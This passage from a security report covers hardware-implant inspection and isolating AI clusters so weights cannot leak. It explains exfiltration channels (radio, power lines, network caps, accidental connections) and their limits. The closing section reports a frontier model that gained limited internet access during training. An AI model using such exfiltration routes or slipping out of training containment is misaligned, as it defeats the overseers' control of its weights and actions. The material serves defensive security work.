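Inspectors need the layout of each circuit board, the list of parts with any permitted substitutes, and drawings of the assembled machine. Makers treat these files as trade secrets. A company that buys thousands of servers at a time can require these files as a condition of purchase, but a small buyer probably can't.

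Inspectors compare a finished board with a reference sample because design files don't show how the board looks in an X-ray image or how it behaves electrically. An attacker could have altered the reference sample too, since it usually comes from the same factory as the other servers.

The risk that the reference sample has itself been altered matters less if the attacker altered only a few units. Suppose 60 of 12,500 servers contain an implant. A reference sample chosen at random has about a 0.5% chance of being one of them. If it is, nearly every other server will differ from it, and inspectors will soon suspect the reference. If they use three or four reference samples, they can easily identify the odd one.

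The comparison fails if the attacker altered every unit, because the reference sample then contains the same implant as the servers. A second reference from another factory, or one bought anonymously through a different dealer, helps if the tampering happened at one factory or in one delivery channel. Inspectors can also take a reference sample completely apart and account for every part in it. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022), a study of electrical board inspection, likewise suggests getting genuine boards directly from the original manufacturer or reverse-engineering one.

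Another approach is to calculate how an untampered board should behave. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) simulates a board's electrical signature from its design files. The researchers tested this on a 242-component board of their own design, measuring one of its three power networks. A server's main board is much larger, and its buyer depends on the maker for accurate files. If the official design already includes the hostile part, the simulated signature will match the tampered board.

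### Photographs

Electronics factories routinely photograph finished boards and use software to look for missing or misplaced parts. The same software can look for extra parts. This is the cheapest method, and it should catch a crude implant on the surface of a board.

Cameras can't show what is inside a power supply, between the layers of a board, or under a heat sink or the metal shields that cover some chips. Inspectors have to remove fans, air ducts and cooling plates to take most of the useful pictures. The pictures take minutes, but disassembling and reassembling a server can take hours. Zhu and colleagues point out that counterfeiters can remove or change the markings on a part. They also bought two batches of one board that looked identical to them but differed electrically.

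How often photographs reveal an implant depends mostly on how well the attacker disguised it, so a detection rate measured on one type of implant may not apply to another. A company can estimate how often its own inspectors catch implants by planting harmless test parts.

### X-rays and tomography

An X-ray image is a shadow picture in which dense materials look darker. It can show the inside of a closed power supply or connector, and the solder joints under a chip. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) recommends X-ray imaging of circuit boards as part of a security strategy. In 1984, X-ray imaging also confirmed the Soviet typewriter implants.

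Servers contain much more metal than typewriters. The fraction of X-rays that passes through a material of thickness x is

e^(−μx),

where μ depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. For copper and X-rays of 100 kiloelectronvolts, μ is about 4.1 per centimeter. One centimeter of copper therefore lets through about 1.6%, and two centimeters only 0.03%. A thick copper heat sink hides almost everything beneath it, so inspectors have to take it off. Aluminum is less of a problem, since a centimeter of it lets through more than 60%.

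A silicon chip one millimeter thick, by contrast, lets through about 96% of the same X-rays, so an image shows the metal connections around the chip but hardly any of its circuits. The memory inside an accelerator's package is a stack of many very thin chips. An X-ray might reveal unusual connections in the stack, but not a change to the circuits of one layer.

A server board can have 20 or more layers of copper, with parts on both sides, and a single X-ray image shows them all on top of each other. Computed tomography (CT) separates them by taking many X-ray images from different angles and using them to calculate slices through the board.

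Server boards are hard to inspect with CT because of their size. If a board 50 centimeters wide fills a detector 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.125 millimeters. That is fine enough to find an extra chip, but the layers inside a board are often closer together than that. Scanning a region five centimeters wide gives ten times finer detail, but a square board of this size has 100 such regions, so at half an hour per scan it would take 50 hours. The board's flat shape also makes scanning harder, because X-rays that enter from the edge have to cross its whole width.

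A company could reasonably use ordinary X-rays on all the servers it inspects and CT only on suspicious areas. It shouldn't assume a high detection rate for either. Little public evidence shows how often either method reveals an implant in a real server, and a capable attacker can design parts that don't show up, as Mossad did for its pagers.

### Measuring a board's impedance

Electrical measurements don't require a clear view of the board. One such measurement is impedance, a circuit's opposition to alternating current, which varies with the current's frequency. Every part connected to a board's power supply affects the impedance of the power network, so an added chip that draws power from the board changes it slightly.

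Zhu and colleagues measured this with a network analyzer, an instrument that sends weak signals into a circuit and records how the circuit responds. They probed several points on an unpowered board at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. This gave one curve for each point and each pair of points, or n(n + 1)/2 curves for n points. They calculated how far these curves differed from those of genuine boards. A suitable alarm threshold is the average difference between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

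The board is off during the measurement, so an implant doesn't have to be active to be detected. This is a considerable advantage over watching for suspicious behavior. The results were good, but few boards were tested.

| Board | What differed | Boards compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Due, a small controller board | Small chips added to the design | 5 genuine, 5 altered | No errors |
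| PC motherboard | One transistor | 4 and 3 | No errors |
| Network card | Counterfeit cards | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | No errors, even when measured through a motherboard |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | Recycled main chip | 3 genuine, 2 altered | No errors |
| PYNQ-Z2 development board | Recycled main chip | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Errors with a single threshold |
| Arduino Uno, a small controller board | Copies from two other vendors | 13 genuine, 26 copies | No errors |

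Testing five genuine boards without a false alarm is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 45%, a test of five boards would still produce none about 5% of the time. Even the 13 genuine Arduino Uno boards rule out only rates above about 21% with 95% confidence. Similarly, with only five altered boards tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 55%. The method may be far better than this, but finding out would require testing it on hundreds of server boards.

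Differences between genuine boards can cause false alarms. The seven motherboards were all legitimate, but they came from two production lines that had used different transistors. The researchers treated one group as counterfeit for the experiment, and the measurements separated the groups perfectly. In a real inspection, the three boards treated as counterfeit would have been false alarms. The errors on the PYNQ-Z2 arose similarly, because a genuine board with a main chip from another week could differ from other genuine boards more than an altered board did. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting reference measurements from several batches. This worked well on the Arduino Uno, but it requires more boards that the inspectors trust.

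Accuracy also depends on how many points inspectors measure. On the Arduino Due, a single point gave an accuracy of 62% to 91%, depending on its location, while any four points gave 100%. The PC motherboard had more than 30 separate supply voltages, and an AI server probably has more. The researchers measured only one of the motherboard's supplies. Measuring 30 supplies at three points each would produce 180 curves and take three hours at one minute per curve, although a fixture that presses all the probes onto the board at once could make it much faster.

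Related work applies similar measurements to single chips. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes a portable analyzer that measures how much of a signal a chip's power network reflects. Aged and genuine chips gave visibly different curves, so the method needed no special test firmware or machine learning to tell them apart. The researchers present it as a complement to ScatterVerif, their framework for checking boards, so that inspectors could use one technique for the whole system.

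An alarm is more useful if it helps inspectors find the altered part. In *There's Waldo* (2025), researchers altered boards in different ways and trained a program to classify the resulting impedance curves. The program was right 96.7% of the time. They also calculated which frequencies influenced each decision, a clue to the type of part involved. They tested the program only on kinds of tampering they had prepared, so its accuracy on a new kind of implant is largely unknown.

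### Sensors built into the machine

An inspector with probes can only measure a board occasionally. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) describes measuring it with an FPGA on the board itself, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. One part of the FPGA drew a current that rose and fell at a chosen frequency, and another part measured how much the voltage dropped. Dividing the change in voltage by the change in current gives the impedance at that frequency. A scan of 152 frequencies took seconds.

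The researchers scanned each board 105 times before and after altering it. Two series of scans of an untouched board differed by at most 1.67 milliohms on average. Removing three small capacitors caused a difference of 3.83 milliohms, and adding a resistor caused a difference of 52 milliohms. Holding a probe close to the chip without touching it caused a difference of nearly 14 milliohms, and polishing the surface of the chip's package caused a difference of 18 milliohms. These figures are differences at the most affected frequency, not detection rates. The researchers took all the measurements at room temperature on small development boards, whereas a training server is hotter and electrically noisier.

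The sensor compares a board with its own earlier record, so it avoids being confused by differences between batches. But someone has to make that record in a trusted place before any tampering, because an implant already on the board would become part of the record. Such sensors are therefore most useful after a thorough first inspection, to check for later changes.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) extends the idea to packages with several chips on a shared base, such as accelerators. The chips share a power network, so a sensor in one of them may detect a change to its neighbors or to the base. This could reveal some changes that heat sinks and stacked memory hide from other methods. But except on an FPGA, the sensor has to be designed into the chip, so AI companies would have to ask accelerator makers for it years in advance.

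### Looking inside a chip

None of these methods can show whether a chip's circuits match their design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of a method that can. The test covered four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers.

A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Filler cells with no function occupy the gaps. One team couldn't alter finished chips, so it made ten changes to the design files for each chip, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. It added logic cells in four places and replaced one cell with another in six. The other team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

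That team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. It joined thousands of images, aligned them with the design file and cropped out each cell. Software then searched for added cells by checking for metal connections where the design called for filler, and for replaced cells by comparing every cell with another of the type named in the design.

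Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the metal connections. Their results cover only the replaced cells.

| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Imaging time | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
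|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The first analysis found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms. A single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells at 28 nanometers, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The university's researchers expect better results with a clean room and microscopes made for photographing chips.

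The better software found the three missing changes, but Dorschel and colleagues also found a problem that better software can't solve: some cells with different functions look the same in these images. Such pairs were most common on the newest chip. The study considered only swaps between standard cells, so its result doesn't cover every change a hostile factory could make. Chip designers can remove much of the risk by avoiding the look-alike cells. In a 28-nanometer test design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013%.

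For an AI company, chip size is a bigger obstacle. The microscope needed 36 hours for less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. The main chip of an H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so at that speed one microscope would take roughly three and a half years. Newer chips also have smaller features, which need finer images. However, University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times from under a minute to about 30 days for the same small chip, depending on the settings. Many microscopes can also work in parallel.

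The number of false alarms also grows with the number of cells on the chip. The 28-nanometer chip produced 360 false alarms among about 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000. Dorschel and colleagues' method would still produce about 62,000 on a chip of that size.

The examination destroys the chip, because someone has to remove the silicon covering the cells before the microscope can photograph them. X-ray tomography leaves the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues explain that it either needs the intense beam of a particle accelerator or gives too little detail. A buyer can therefore only check other chips of the same kind as the ones it will use.

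Checking a chip against its intended design also requires the maker's layout file. A company that designs its own accelerators has this file, but a customer of Nvidia or AMD doesn't. Without it, the customer could compare two chips with each other, but this would miss a hostile change present in both.

Destroying a few chips to examine them can still be worthwhile, since a factory makes all chips of one design with the same set of masks, which work like stencils. An attacker who changes the masks changes every chip made with them, so examining one could be enough. If only a tenth of the chips are altered, inspectors would have to examine 29 to have a 95% chance of including one of them.

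*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ordinary physical inspection as ready to use, though labor-intensive. But it cites an assessment that the highest level of assurance, which includes destructive testing of hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That assessment seems right for leading accelerators. Chip imaging is more practical for small, security-critical chips, such as those that store keys, because they have far less area to photograph.

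### When something looks wrong

Most differences that inspectors find will be harmless. Suppose a method flags 1% of unaltered servers and 80% of altered ones, and a company uses it on 625 of its 12,500 servers. If five of the 12,500 are altered, the inspectors can expect about six false alarms and 0.2 real finds, so each alarm has about a 3% chance of being real. People who have investigated 30 harmless alarms in a row may investigate the next one less carefully.

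Rechecking flagged servers with a different method can remove most false alarms. If impedance measurements and X-rays each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000 unaltered servers. Inspectors could then remove the suspicious part and examine it closely. They should also ask the maker whether it changed a component, but check the answer against dated records, since an attacker at the factory might have supplied it.

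Some cases will remain unclear. A company with thousands of servers can do without one that has a part or alteration nobody can explain, and should keep that server as evidence.

One confirmed implant justifies a much larger search. If inspectors find one altered server in a random 5% of a cluster, the best simple estimate is about 20 altered servers in the whole cluster. The company should then examine everything that came from the same factory or traveled by the same route, starting with machines that have access to weights or keys.

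### How many servers to inspect

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. Let N be the number of servers, n the number that inspectors choose at random, k the number that are altered, and d the chance that inspectors recognize an altered server when they examine it. Each altered server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so inspectors find it with probability dn/N. The chance that they find at least one is about

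1 − (1 − dn/N)ᵏ.

If inspectors examine 625 servers, or 5% of the total, and never miss an implant, they have a 5% chance of detecting tampering when one server is altered and about a 95% chance when 60 are. If they recognize only 80% of the altered servers they examine, their chance of detecting tampering when 60 are altered falls to about 91%.

The formula is approximate because choosing one server slightly changes the odds for the rest. In this example, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar approximation to decide how many items of nuclear material its inspectors should check. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation reduces the required sample by at most three items in all relevant cases.

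With d at 80%, the chance of finding at least one altered server is:

| Servers inspected | 1 altered | 10 altered | 60 altered | 600 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 0.8% | 8% | 38% | 99% |
| 625 (5%) | 4% | 34% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,500 (20%) | 16% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 12,500 (all) | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Inspecting a sample of servers is a good defense against a saboteur who needs to alter many of them. But a thief who wants an encryption key may need only one implant in the right server, and a 5% sample will almost certainly miss it.

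The IAEA starts from the number of items someone would have to tamper with to obtain enough material for a weapon. An AI company can similarly ask how many servers an attacker would need to alter. Broad sabotage might take 60 altered servers, in which case 625 inspections would be sensible. Stealing a key takes only one, so the company would need to inspect nearly the whole group.

Finding no altered servers in a sample can show only that they are rarer than some level, not that there are none. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) makes the same point about sampling for pests. If inspectors examine 625 of the 12,500 servers with a method that never misses an alteration, and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 59 of the 12,500 are altered. If the method catches only 80% of the altered servers examined, that limit rises to 74.

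The formula's weakest assumption is that inspectors miss each implant independently. An attacker will probably use the same implant in all 60 servers. If there is a 20% chance that the inspectors' methods can't reveal that design at all, their chance of finding an implant is 80% of 95%, or about 76%, and examining more servers can't raise it above 80%. At that point, a second method that works on a different principle would help more than a larger sample.

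If misses are independent, the result depends on d, the share of implants an inspection reveals, times n, the number of servers inspected. A quick check can therefore be better than a slower, more thorough one. Suppose a ten-minute inspection reveals 30% of implants and an eight-hour inspection reveals 90%. In the same working time, the quick check covers 48 times as many servers, which makes dn 16 times as large. A company should still do both, because a well-disguised implant might pass any number of quick checks.

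### What it costs to inspect every server

Suppose a thorough inspection, with disassembly, photographs, X-rays, electrical measurements and a final test, takes two people four hours. These are the costs if one person works 1,700 hours a year:

| What the company inspects | Working hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 critical servers | 1,600 | 0.9 |
| A random 5%, or 625 servers | 5,000 | 2.9 |
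| All 12,500 servers | 100,000 | 59 |

At $200,000 per person-year, inspecting the whole cluster would cost about $12 million, not counting equipment. If each accelerator costs $30,000, the accelerators alone cost $3 billion, so the labor would add about 0.4% to that. A company that expects a top-priority attack by a state could afford this.

Delay could cost more than labor. If the accelerators lose their value evenly over five years, an idle week costs about $11.5 million, nearly as much as inspecting every server. The company should therefore inspect servers as they arrive, while construction of the next hall continues, rather than hold up a finished cluster. Opening every server also breaks some of them. If 1% fail afterward, the company has 125 extra repairs, and each brings more people and spare parts into contact with the cluster.

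The inspectors are a risk too, because their job gives them the tools and time to work inside open servers. If each inspector has a 2% chance of working for an attacker, a team of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one who does. Having inspectors work in randomly chosen pairs reduces the risk, but using far fewer inspectors reduces it more.

Most companies would use inspectors' time best by checking a random sample of the whole cluster and fully inspecting the few servers that store keys, manage other machines or pass data out of the protected network. This would take about four person-years in the example. Choosing those critical servers at random from a larger delivery lowers the risk further. If one of 2,000 ordinary servers has been altered and the company picks 20 for these roles, there is a 1% chance that the altered server is among them. An inspection that catches 80%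 of implants cuts the chance that it goes into service in one of these roles to 0.2%.

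## Isolating the cluster so that hidden hardware cannot send data out

Even a thorough inspection can miss a well-disguised implant, so a company has to plan for one already working in the cluster. An implant meant for theft is useless until its data reaches the attacker, so the company can try to block every route the data might take. Isolation does much less against sabotage, which doesn't require sending data out.

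### Five ways out

The possible routes differ greatly in how much they can carry. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Way out | What it could carry | Main barriers | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster's own network | A whole model, if any path leads outside | No external connections; a hardware cap on outgoing data | Keys and other short messages |
| Radio | A whole model, if nothing blocks the signal | Shielded racks and rooms; distance from the nearest outsider | Very slow signals |
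| Power lines | Keys | Filters and power conditioning | Slow changes in power use |
| Removable media | A whole model | Disabled ports; media with little capacity; approval by several people | Authorized bulk transfers |
| People who carry parts away | A whole model | A ban on personal devices; destruction of old parts on site | Anything small enough to hide |

Servers can still send radio signals after their wireless cards are removed. RAND lists demonstrations in which researchers used ordinary parts as transmitters, including a computer's speakers, a drive cable and the connection to its memory. At SL4, RAND recommends removing cameras, speakers and antennas and blocking USB ports. Thiergart and colleagues ban all wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, the hardened areas where a company may handle protected information, and also require soundproof walls.

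Under RAND's SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network on removable media, and each disk or other medium may hold at most a hundredth of the model's weights. RAND suggests optical discs, which are easy to destroy. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month by all routes combined. At that rate, a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 20 months to leave.

Searching people at the exit is less dependable than disabling ports and destroying retired parts on site. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and guards can't reliably find one on a person who wants to hide it. The other two measures help keep people from getting data they could carry out.

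### A network inside a network

The SL5 standard isolates weights in two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several buildings, including offices in other cities, through encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines used to train, run and study the protected models. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

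Code and requests enter an enclave through a controlled boundary, and results leave through it at a limited speed. Thiergart and colleagues require any cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through a hardened or alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Classified facilities normally need such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

Controlling the cluster's boundary is much easier than watching everything inside it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of widely used standards, the networks that connect accelerators have no points where defenders could inspect or block traffic. Ordinary monitoring tools may also not keep up with the volume of traffic. A company can check a narrow outgoing link far more thoroughly.

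### How low to set the cap

The cap should make stealing a model through the network take longer than the model stays valuable. If the weights take up S bytes and must not leave within T seconds, the average outgoing rate has to stay below

R = 8S / T.

For one terabyte and one year, the rate is 8 × 10¹² bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 254 kilobits per second. For two years of protection, the company has to halve the rate.

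Such a cap would barely work, because a thief may not need the full file. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will store each weight in 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. Its example for SL4 is a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year across all network connections. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second.

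That is slow for a computer, but it allows about 1,600 characters of plain text per second, enough for a 300-page book every six minutes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to need even less bandwidth, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave. Work that produces a lot of data can stay inside the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold as an open question. Any threshold they set should apply to all enclaves combined. If 20 enclaves hold the same one-terabyte model and each may send 254 kilobits per second, implants in all of them could each send a different part of the model and together send all of it in 18 days.

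The standard requires hardware to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the software could raise a limit set in software. RAND gives the example of a cable that can carry only so much data. Such a cable is safer than a fast link with a programmable limiter, because someone could have tampered with the limiter. Incoming data doesn't need the same limit, so a company can bring in code and training data over a separate, fast, one-way link.

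### Where the cap has no effect

A cap on the network's speed limits only the data sent over that network. If an implant has its own radio, the company has to rely on shielding to block the signal.

A bandwidth cap also can't stop a short message such as an encryption key. Even at 12.7 kilobits per second, a 256-bit key takes about a fiftieth of a second to send. Monitoring is unlikely to help if the attacker hides the key in normal traffic. At 254 kilobits per second, about 22 billion bits leave in a day, so a key spread over the day would make up only about one bit in 86 million.

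Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to look for hidden messages and unusual traffic, and RAND recommends adding noise and random delays to outgoing connections. These measures make hidden messages slower and less reliable, but a key is so short that an attacker can send it repeatedly. It is safer to assume that a key may leak and to keep every encrypted copy of the weights out of the attacker's reach.

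### What 100 decibels of shielding does

A closed metal box weakens radio waves because the waves drive currents in the metal that reflect and absorb them. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the power by a factor of ten. For systems in Weight Enclaves that process protected models, Thiergart and colleagues require racks that meet an NSA specification or an equivalent. The specification calls for a reduction of 100 dB from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which turns one watt inside the rack into a ten-billionth of a watt outside.

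How much data can still get through depends on the strength of the remaining signal compared with the background noise. The highest possible rate is

C = B × log₂(1 + P/N),

where B is the width of the radio channel, P the power that reaches the receiver and N the power of the noise. The table assumes a one-watt transmitter at 2.4 gigahertz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, with a 20-megahertz channel. The receiver is 100 meters away in open air and has a simple antenna, and the only noise is the unavoidable kind caused by heat.

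| Shielding | Power cut by a factor of | Highest possible rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 340 Mbit/s | 7 hours |
| 25 dB | 316 | 170 Mbit/s | 13 hours |
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 75 Mbit/s | 30 hours |
| 60 dB | 1 million | 3.4 Mbit/s | 27 days |
| 80 dB | 100 million | 36 kbit/s | 7 years |
| 100 dB | 10 billion | 360 bit/s | 700 years |

Weak shielding therefore does little to stop a thief from sending out the weights, while strong shielding makes it infeasible. Neither reliably stops the theft of a key, because sending one out could take less than a second even through 100 dB of shielding.

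Real radios are much slower than these rates, and walls and interference weaken the signal further. But a large dish antenna could collect about a thousand times as much power as a simple one, which would cancel out 30 dB of shielding. This is a good reason to shield the room as well as the racks, as the SL5 standard does.

Distance also weakens the signal, by another 20 dB if the nearest place an outsider could put a receiver is one kilometer away instead of 100 meters. A site surrounded by a kilometer of guarded land could therefore use 80 dB racks and be about as well protected as a city site with 100 dB racks. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether racks need the full specification, and the answer should depend partly on the site.

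The specification only covers frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. Some ordinary wireless equipment operates well above that, where small openings leak more, so a company should test its racks at higher frequencies too.

### Doors, pipes and fiber

A metal shield leaks almost entirely through its openings, and an AI rack needs many of them.

Doors leak along their edges, where metal has to press against metal all the way around. The trade magazine gb&d gives example ratings of 25 to 40 dB for shielded doors. If a door lets through one ten-thousandth of the power (40 dB) and the walls one ten-billionth (100 dB), the whole enclosure provides only about 40 dB. A company that wants 100 dB therefore needs much better doors and has to keep their contact surfaces clean and undamaged. An open rack gives no protection, and technicians at a large site open racks every day, so the room's own shielding has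 to be good enough to protect the weights during repairs.

Liquid-cooled racks also need pipes. Lenovo's specification for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system calls for 59 to 71 liters of coolant a minute, depending on the water temperature. At two meters per second, 71 liters a minute requires a pipe about 27 millimeters wide. A metal pipe lets through radio waves only above a cutoff frequency,

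f = 1.84c / (πd),

where c is the speed of light and d is the pipe's inner diameter. For an empty 27-millimeter pipe, the cutoff is about 6.4 gigahertz, so waves between that and 10 gigahertz could pass through. Water lowers the cutoff to about 0.7 gigahertz, but it also absorbs radio waves at these frequencies. A calculation for an empty pipe can therefore be badly wrong, and the company should measure the leakage with coolant in the pipes.

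Engineers can fix most of this by dividing the opening into narrow metal channels. A channel five millimeters wide has a cutoff of about 35 gigahertz when empty. Well below the cutoff, a signal weakens by about 30 dB for every five millimeters it travels, so a channel less than two centimeters long can weaken it by 100 dB. The pipe also has to be metal where it crosses the shield, and connected to the shield all the way around. A plastic hose would leave an open hole, and a metal pipe without that connection could pick up signals inside and radiate them outside like an antenna.

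Optical fiber is much better than copper cable for crossing a shield, because glass doesn't conduct electricity and a fiber fits easily through a narrow metal channel. But some fiber cables have metal armor or strengthening wires, which installers have to remove or connect to the shield. A rack with 72 accelerators may need dozens of fibers, and one badly fitted channel can let signals through even if all the others are fitted well. The light in the fiber can also carry data out, so shielding doesn't replace the cap.

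Few existing data centers have any of these protections. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such emissions except for classified facilities. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to build these protections in during construction as far as possible. Nevo proposes government funding to bring emission-control technology into commercial hardware and notes that the US government has been reluctant to share some of its related anti-tamper technology.

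### Signals in the power supply

Power cables run through the shield, so they need filters that let through the grid's 50 or 60 Hz current and block higher frequencies. Without a filter, a cable could carry radio signals out of the rack, and someone with access to the wiring could study fast changes in the machines' power use. The SL5 standard requires dedicated power conditioning for Red Zones.

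No filter can block slow changes in power draw, because a machine that uses more power has to draw more from outside. An implant could send perhaps a bit per second by varying the machine's power use, which is enough to leak an encryption key in a few minutes but far too slow for model weights. Swings in the training cluster's own power use would make the signal hard to read, though an attacker could repeat it for weeks. Batteries between the grid and the racks can smooth out some of the slow changes. A simpler precaution is to keep outsiders away from the electrical equipment near the racks, since the signal is harder to pick out farther away, where the power draw of thousands of machines is combined.

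### Searching for transmitters

Good shielding makes a hidden transmitter easier to find. Outside a shielded room, a weak signal can be lost among signals from phones, broadcasts and Wi-Fi. Inside one where wireless devices are banned, there should be no deliberate radio signals, so inspectors only have to distinguish a transmitter from the electrical noise of the servers.

RAND's detailed list for SL5 adds to the monthly sweeps of SL3. It calls for regular inspections, for example weekly, of every device in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. These inspections would catch some crude additions but probably not a radio inside a sealed part. Handheld detectors can find electronics that are switched off, but they don't help much either, because servers are full of electronics.

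A radio sweep is more likely to catch an implant that transmits for longer. One that sends a terabyte at one megabit per second needs 93 days, so it would be active during about three monthly sweeps. One that takes a second each month to send a key has only about a 1% chance of transmitting during an eight-hour sweep. The Moscow typewriter bugs also transmitted only in short bursts. Receivers that record continuously inside the shield would be better than occasional sweeps, particularly if they can pick up short signals over a wide range of frequencies. The company should buy the receivers from a different supplier than its servers.

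### Isolated networks that turn out to be connected

Networks that are supposed to be isolated often have outside connections. The best-known figure, which an expert gave RAND, is about 300 unintended communications a year on isolated classified networks. Many of these networks run software that constantly tries to reach the internet, and each success reveals a connection that should not exist.

RAND doesn't make clear whether the figure applies to each network or to a group of them. A connection appears almost every day if the figure is for a single network, but only about three times a year on each network if it covers 100 of them. How long the connections lasted and how much data they could have carried are also unknown. Still, organizations with classified networks have strict rules and decades of practice, so there is little reason to expect an AI company to do better at first.

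A single accidental internet connection, open for an hour at one gigabit per second, could carry 450 gigabytes, almost half of a one-terabyte model. This is the best argument for the SL5 standard's two layers. If someone accidentally connects the outer network to the internet, data from a Weight Enclave still has to pass through the cap of 254 kilobits per second, so only about 114 megabytes can leave in an hour. The cap doesn't help if the accidental connection starts inside the enclave, so the company should allow as few people and devices there as it can.

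Attackers can also provoke such mistakes. RAND describes how they might disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to fix it, connect outside equipment to the isolated network. RAND's SL5 therefore forbids breaking security rules even when the system is down. That rule is hard to follow when an outage stops a training run worth millions of dollars a day.

RAND recommends automated tests like those used on classified networks, along with people who look for creative ways to get data out. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on also requires such tests, but they leave the frequency to each company. The harm from an undetected connection would outweigh the effort of continuous testing. However, software that tries to reach the internet can find only network connections, not an implant's private radio.

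### What isolation costs

A cap on outgoing data most restricts services offered to the public. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens (short pieces of words) per second sends about 200 characters, or 1.6 kilobits, per second. A cap of 254 kilobits per second would allow about 160 such conversations at once. A million simultaneous conversations need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to send a terabyte in 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the cluster.

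A company could keep its most sensitive model for internal use and run a less sensitive one outside the enclave for the public. This fits the main case Thiergart and colleagues consider, a lab that uses its models to do its own AI research. For models that must serve the public, RAND suggests sealed devices that hold the weights and can only run or adjust the model, but in 2024 it knew of no such device.

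Researchers would lose much of their freedom in how they work. They could use the SL5 Network from a remote office only if the office met the same building rules, and they could not log in from home. Inside a Weight Enclave, they could not write and run code interactively, because the company must test and sign all code before it runs. An experiment that now takes an afternoon of trial and error might take days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

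Training across several sites may become impossible. Machines that train one model together have to exchange gradients. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending them once under a cap of 254 kilobits per second would take about two years. A courier with an encrypted disk could deliver them in a day, but training normally requires an exchange every few seconds or minutes. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance lines could ever be safe enough to replace the disks.

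The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about capping output. Some called it an extremely useful measure that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would do severe harm. Both groups may be right about different uses. The cap is more than enough for a team that reads summaries and test scores, but far too low for a public service or a training run split between cities. It is very effective against the theft of weights through the network but does not protect keys. The case for a cap is strong for a company that fears the theft of weights and can train at one site.

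Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Building full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo, who recommends a feasibility study first, then small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones, and only then full-scale construction.

### OpenAI's move offline

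OpenAI has already accepted part of this burden, though its aim was to contain its own models. On October 23, 2026, it announced that it was cutting off internet access for frontier models during training, after what *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes as a series of incidents. One model had gained limited internet access in September. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

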